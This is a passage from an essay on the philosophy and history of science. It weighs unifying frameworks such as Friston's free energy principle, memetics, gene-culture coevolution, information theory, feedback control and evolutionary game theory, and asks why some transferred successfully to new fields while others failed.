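Karl Friston, a neuroscientist in London, has proposed a framework that its supporters apply to brains, single cells and whole societies. Roughly, anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings must behave as if it were minimizing surprise. The surprise of a sensation s is −log p(s), where p(s) is how probable the sensation is for that kind of thing. A fish finds itself out of water very rarely, so being there is very surprising for a fish. Nothing can calculate surprise directly in most cases, so Friston uses a quantity that is never smaller, the variational free energy:

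F = −log p(s) + D

Here D measures how far the system's implicit beliefs about the causes of its sensations are from the correct ones, and it is never negative.

Critics asked why an animal that minimizes surprise doesn't sit in a dark room forever. Friston and two colleagues replied in 2012 that animals expect to move about and eat, so a dark room is surprising to them. A moment in the dark has a surprise of 6.6 bits if we assume the creature is there 1% of the time, but about 0.01 bits if we assume 99%. An observer who chooses these probabilities after watching the creature can make nearly any behavior minimize surprise, just as any behavior fits some utility function.

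Friston accepts that observations can't refute the free energy principle, and compares it with the principle of least action in physics. He thinks scientists can still test particular theories of how the brain carries it out. Some critics reply that the principle then adds little to those theories. Miguel Aguilera and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in the simple systems they could solve exactly, the conditions its mathematics requires hold only in a narrow range of cases. Virgo's theorem about regulators came partly from an effort to remove such assumptions, and his team doesn't know whether the two results are precisely related.

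Researchers in this tradition have applied their ideas to psychiatry. Patients with schizophrenia are less likely than other people to see a hollow mask as a normal face, which suggests that their expectations have too little influence on what they see. But in 2017 Albert Powers and colleagues found that people who hear voices were more likely to hear a tone they had learned to expect when it wasn't there, which suggests that their expectations had too much influence. Both may be true of different parts of the brain, but a theory that allows either result doesn't predict which one an experiment will find. Models of how brains combine expectation with evidence make their own predictions, so they are likely to survive even if researchers abandon the principle.

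### Memetics and gene-culture coevolution

Two programs that began in 1976 applied Darwinian ideas to culture. Richard Dawkins proposed in *The Selfish Gene* that tunes, ideas and fashions are "memes", replicators that spread from mind to mind as genes spread from body to body. That year Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published the first of their mathematical models of people who inherit both genes and culture. The *Journal of Memetics* opened in 1997 and closed in 2005 for lack of good submissions, while the second program, gene-culture coevolution, became an active field. *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (Chvaja 2020) compares the two.

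| | Memetics | Gene-culture coevolution |
|---|---|---|
| What spreads | Memes, which copy themselves as genes do | Any trait people learn from others |
| Whom it benefits | The meme, often at its carrier's expense | Usually the people or groups that have the trait |
| How it began | One chapter of a popular book | Mathematical models of when learning from others pays |
| What researchers argued about | What a meme is and where it is | When people copy others, and whom |

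Memeticists never agreed on what a meme is. Robert Aunger thought it was an electrical state of neurons, and William Benzon thought memes were physical things such as pots and songs. Aaron Lynch held that your memory of an earthquake is not a meme, but your memory of a news report about it is. Chvaja traces this preoccupation with definition to Dawkins, who had used memes to illustrate his argument that evolution needs discrete replicators, so his followers felt obliged to find some. Biologists, by contrast, knew a great deal about inheritance before anyone identified DNA as its basis.

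Edmonds (2002), who edited the journal and called himself agnostic about memes, had warned in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* that the field needed one convincing case study, a theory of when a memetic model is better than an ordinary one, and a simulation in which memes emerge without the programmer building them in. He suggested nursery rhymes for the case study, since parents copy them accurately and a rhyme may spread because it is easy to remember. He contrasted them with the fact that the 192 bus goes from Stockport to Manchester. Calling that fact a meme explains nothing, because it spreads by being true and useful, and people check the timetable rather than rely on a long chain of hearsay.

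In the last issue of the *Journal of Memetics*, Edmonds concluded that memetics in the narrow sense had failed, while broader evolutionary work on culture continued under other names. *The Selfish Gene* had offered a new description of culture, but *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) quotes Edmonds as saying that being able to describe something in a framework doesn't mean it has the properties that framework describes "in any significant sense".

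Some of the evidence against memetics was poor. Edmonds had published a graph in which mentions of the word peaked in 2001 and then fell. Tim Tyler, who defends memetics, repeated the search in 2008 and found that mentions rose every year from 1990 to 2006. The drop had appeared because the database had not yet indexed the newest papers when Edmonds searched. Blackmore (2005), in *Why is there still no science of memes?*, claimed that experiments had confirmed several of the theory's key predictions. She had proposed that brains grew large because memes favored good imitators. But gene-culture theorists also expect selection to favor learning from others. According to Chvaja, Blackmore asked in 2019 whether any testable prediction would distinguish memetics from gene-culture theory.

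Boyd and Richerson's models led to experiments. Suppose 60% of people in a group use one kind of fishing net. A newcomer who copies a random person will use it 60% of the time. One who looks at three people and copies the majority will use it 64.8% of the time, so the common net becomes more common. An experimenter can tell these rules apart by counting how often people choose the common option. In a 2008 study, people copied whoever was more successful when they knew who that was, and copied the more common choice when success was equal on average. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of group extinctions in Papua New Guinea to estimate that selection between cultural groups would take 500 to 1,000 years, which is too slow to explain any quicker change.

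The field's best-known example has needed revision. Most mammals, and most people, lose the ability to digest milk sugar after childhood, but a gene that preserves it is common where people have long kept cattle. The hypothesis that the gene spread because people used more milk was specific enough for archaeologists to correct. In 2022 Richard Evershed and colleagues found that Europeans had used milk for thousands of years before the gene became common, and that famine and disease explained its spread better than the amount of milk people used.

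Defenders of memes often appeal to a shared category. Joseph Henrich, Boyd and Richerson had argued that genes and culture are only loosely alike, and that a theory of culture should start from culture's actual properties. *Misunderstood Memetics* quotes them and replies that memes are not merely like genes, because both are instances of replicator dynamics. The dispute resembles the one over generalized Darwinism in economics, but here there are two research programs to compare. Memetics, which insisted on the category, produced little that anyone could test, while the program that studied how people learn made a lasting contribution. Chvaja measures success by how many scientists accept a theory, which he notes is not the same as its being true.

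### Frameworks that transferred

Claude Shannon founded information theory in 1948 to study telephone and telegraph lines. He proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, and that people can send messages with as few errors as they like at any rate below it, but not above it. In 1956 his colleague John Kelly applied the mathematics to gambling. If you can bet at even odds on tosses of a fair coin, and a friend's tips are right 60% of the time, the tips carry about 0.029 bits per toss. Kelly proved that the fastest your money can grow in the long run is also 0.029 doublings per toss, or about 2%, which you achieve by betting 20% of your money on each tip.

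Engineers had a theory of feedback before cybernetics, and biologists have since used it to explain how bacteria behave. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, separated by tumbles that change its direction. If the level of a food chemical rises everywhere, the bacterium tumbles less for a while and then returns to exactly its old rate. Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler predicted in 1997 that this return would stay exact even if the amounts of the cell's proteins changed a lot. Two years later they and colleagues varied one protein about fiftyfold and found that the return was still exact. In 2000 a group that included Doyle explained the result with integral feedback, in which the controller keeps a running total of the error, the difference between the output and its target. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so if such a system settles, it settles at the target.

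Game theory began as a study of rational players. Wasps are not rational, but natural selection favors whichever behavior leaves the most descendants given what other wasps do. In 1967 W. D. Hamilton used this to predict the sex of wasps' offspring when brothers compete for mates. If n mothers lay eggs in the same place, the share of sons should be

(n − 1)/2n

The predicted share of sons is 25% for two mothers, 37.5% for four, and close to half for a large number. A lone mother should produce only enough sons to fertilize her daughters. Later studies of parasitic wasps found that the share of sons rises with the number of mothers, though often not exactly as predicted. Predictions about people have been less reliable. In experiments where one person proposes how to divide some money and another can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, a purely selfish responder would accept a penny,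 but real responders often reject small offers.

These successes all rest on theorems or derivations, but so do some of the failures, since Thom's theorem and Conant and Ashby's are both true. The successes differ in that somebody in the new field could measure the quantities without knowing the outcome. A biologist can count wasp mothers before looking at the sex of their offspring, and a gambler can check how often the tips are right, but nobody could measure a dog's rage except by watching what it did. The successful predictions were also narrow. Hamilton's formula predicts the share of sons, not how a wasp finds its prey. Each prediction also relied on facts from the new field that the general theory didn't contain, such as that brothers mate where they hatch.

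### A list chosen by hindsight

These examples can't tell us how often unifying frameworks succeed. Information theory is on the list because it worked, and the best-known failures are there because they were fashionable first. Frameworks that never attracted followers are missing. To estimate a success rate, we would need to know how many frameworks were proposed, just as we would need to know how many of Alchian's coin tossers started in order to judge the few who kept winning.

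The verdicts also depend on how we divide the history. Cybernetics looks like a failure partly because feedback control has a separate entry, and information theory looks like a success partly because its entry leaves out psychology. Many researchers in psychology hoped in the 1950s to measure thought in bits, and most later gave up. Shannon warned against this enthusiasm in a 1956 editorial, "The Bandwagon", arguing that applying the theory in a new field requires slow work on hypotheses and experiments.

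Catastrophe theory contributed a branch of optics, general systems theory contributed an equation for the growth of fish, and the Santa Fe Institute contributed methods for simulating crowds and epidemics. Researchers who abandoned a framework's general claims often kept its useful tools, so the failure of those claims was no reason to discard everything that came with them.

Some people saw the problems early, so hindsight doesn't explain all of the pattern. Taylor objected to the definition of purpose in 1950, Boulding described the cost of generality in 1956, and Edmonds set his three challenges three years before the *Journal of Memetics* closed. They didn't need to know how things would turn out, because they were checking what the definitions covered and whether anyone had tested them.
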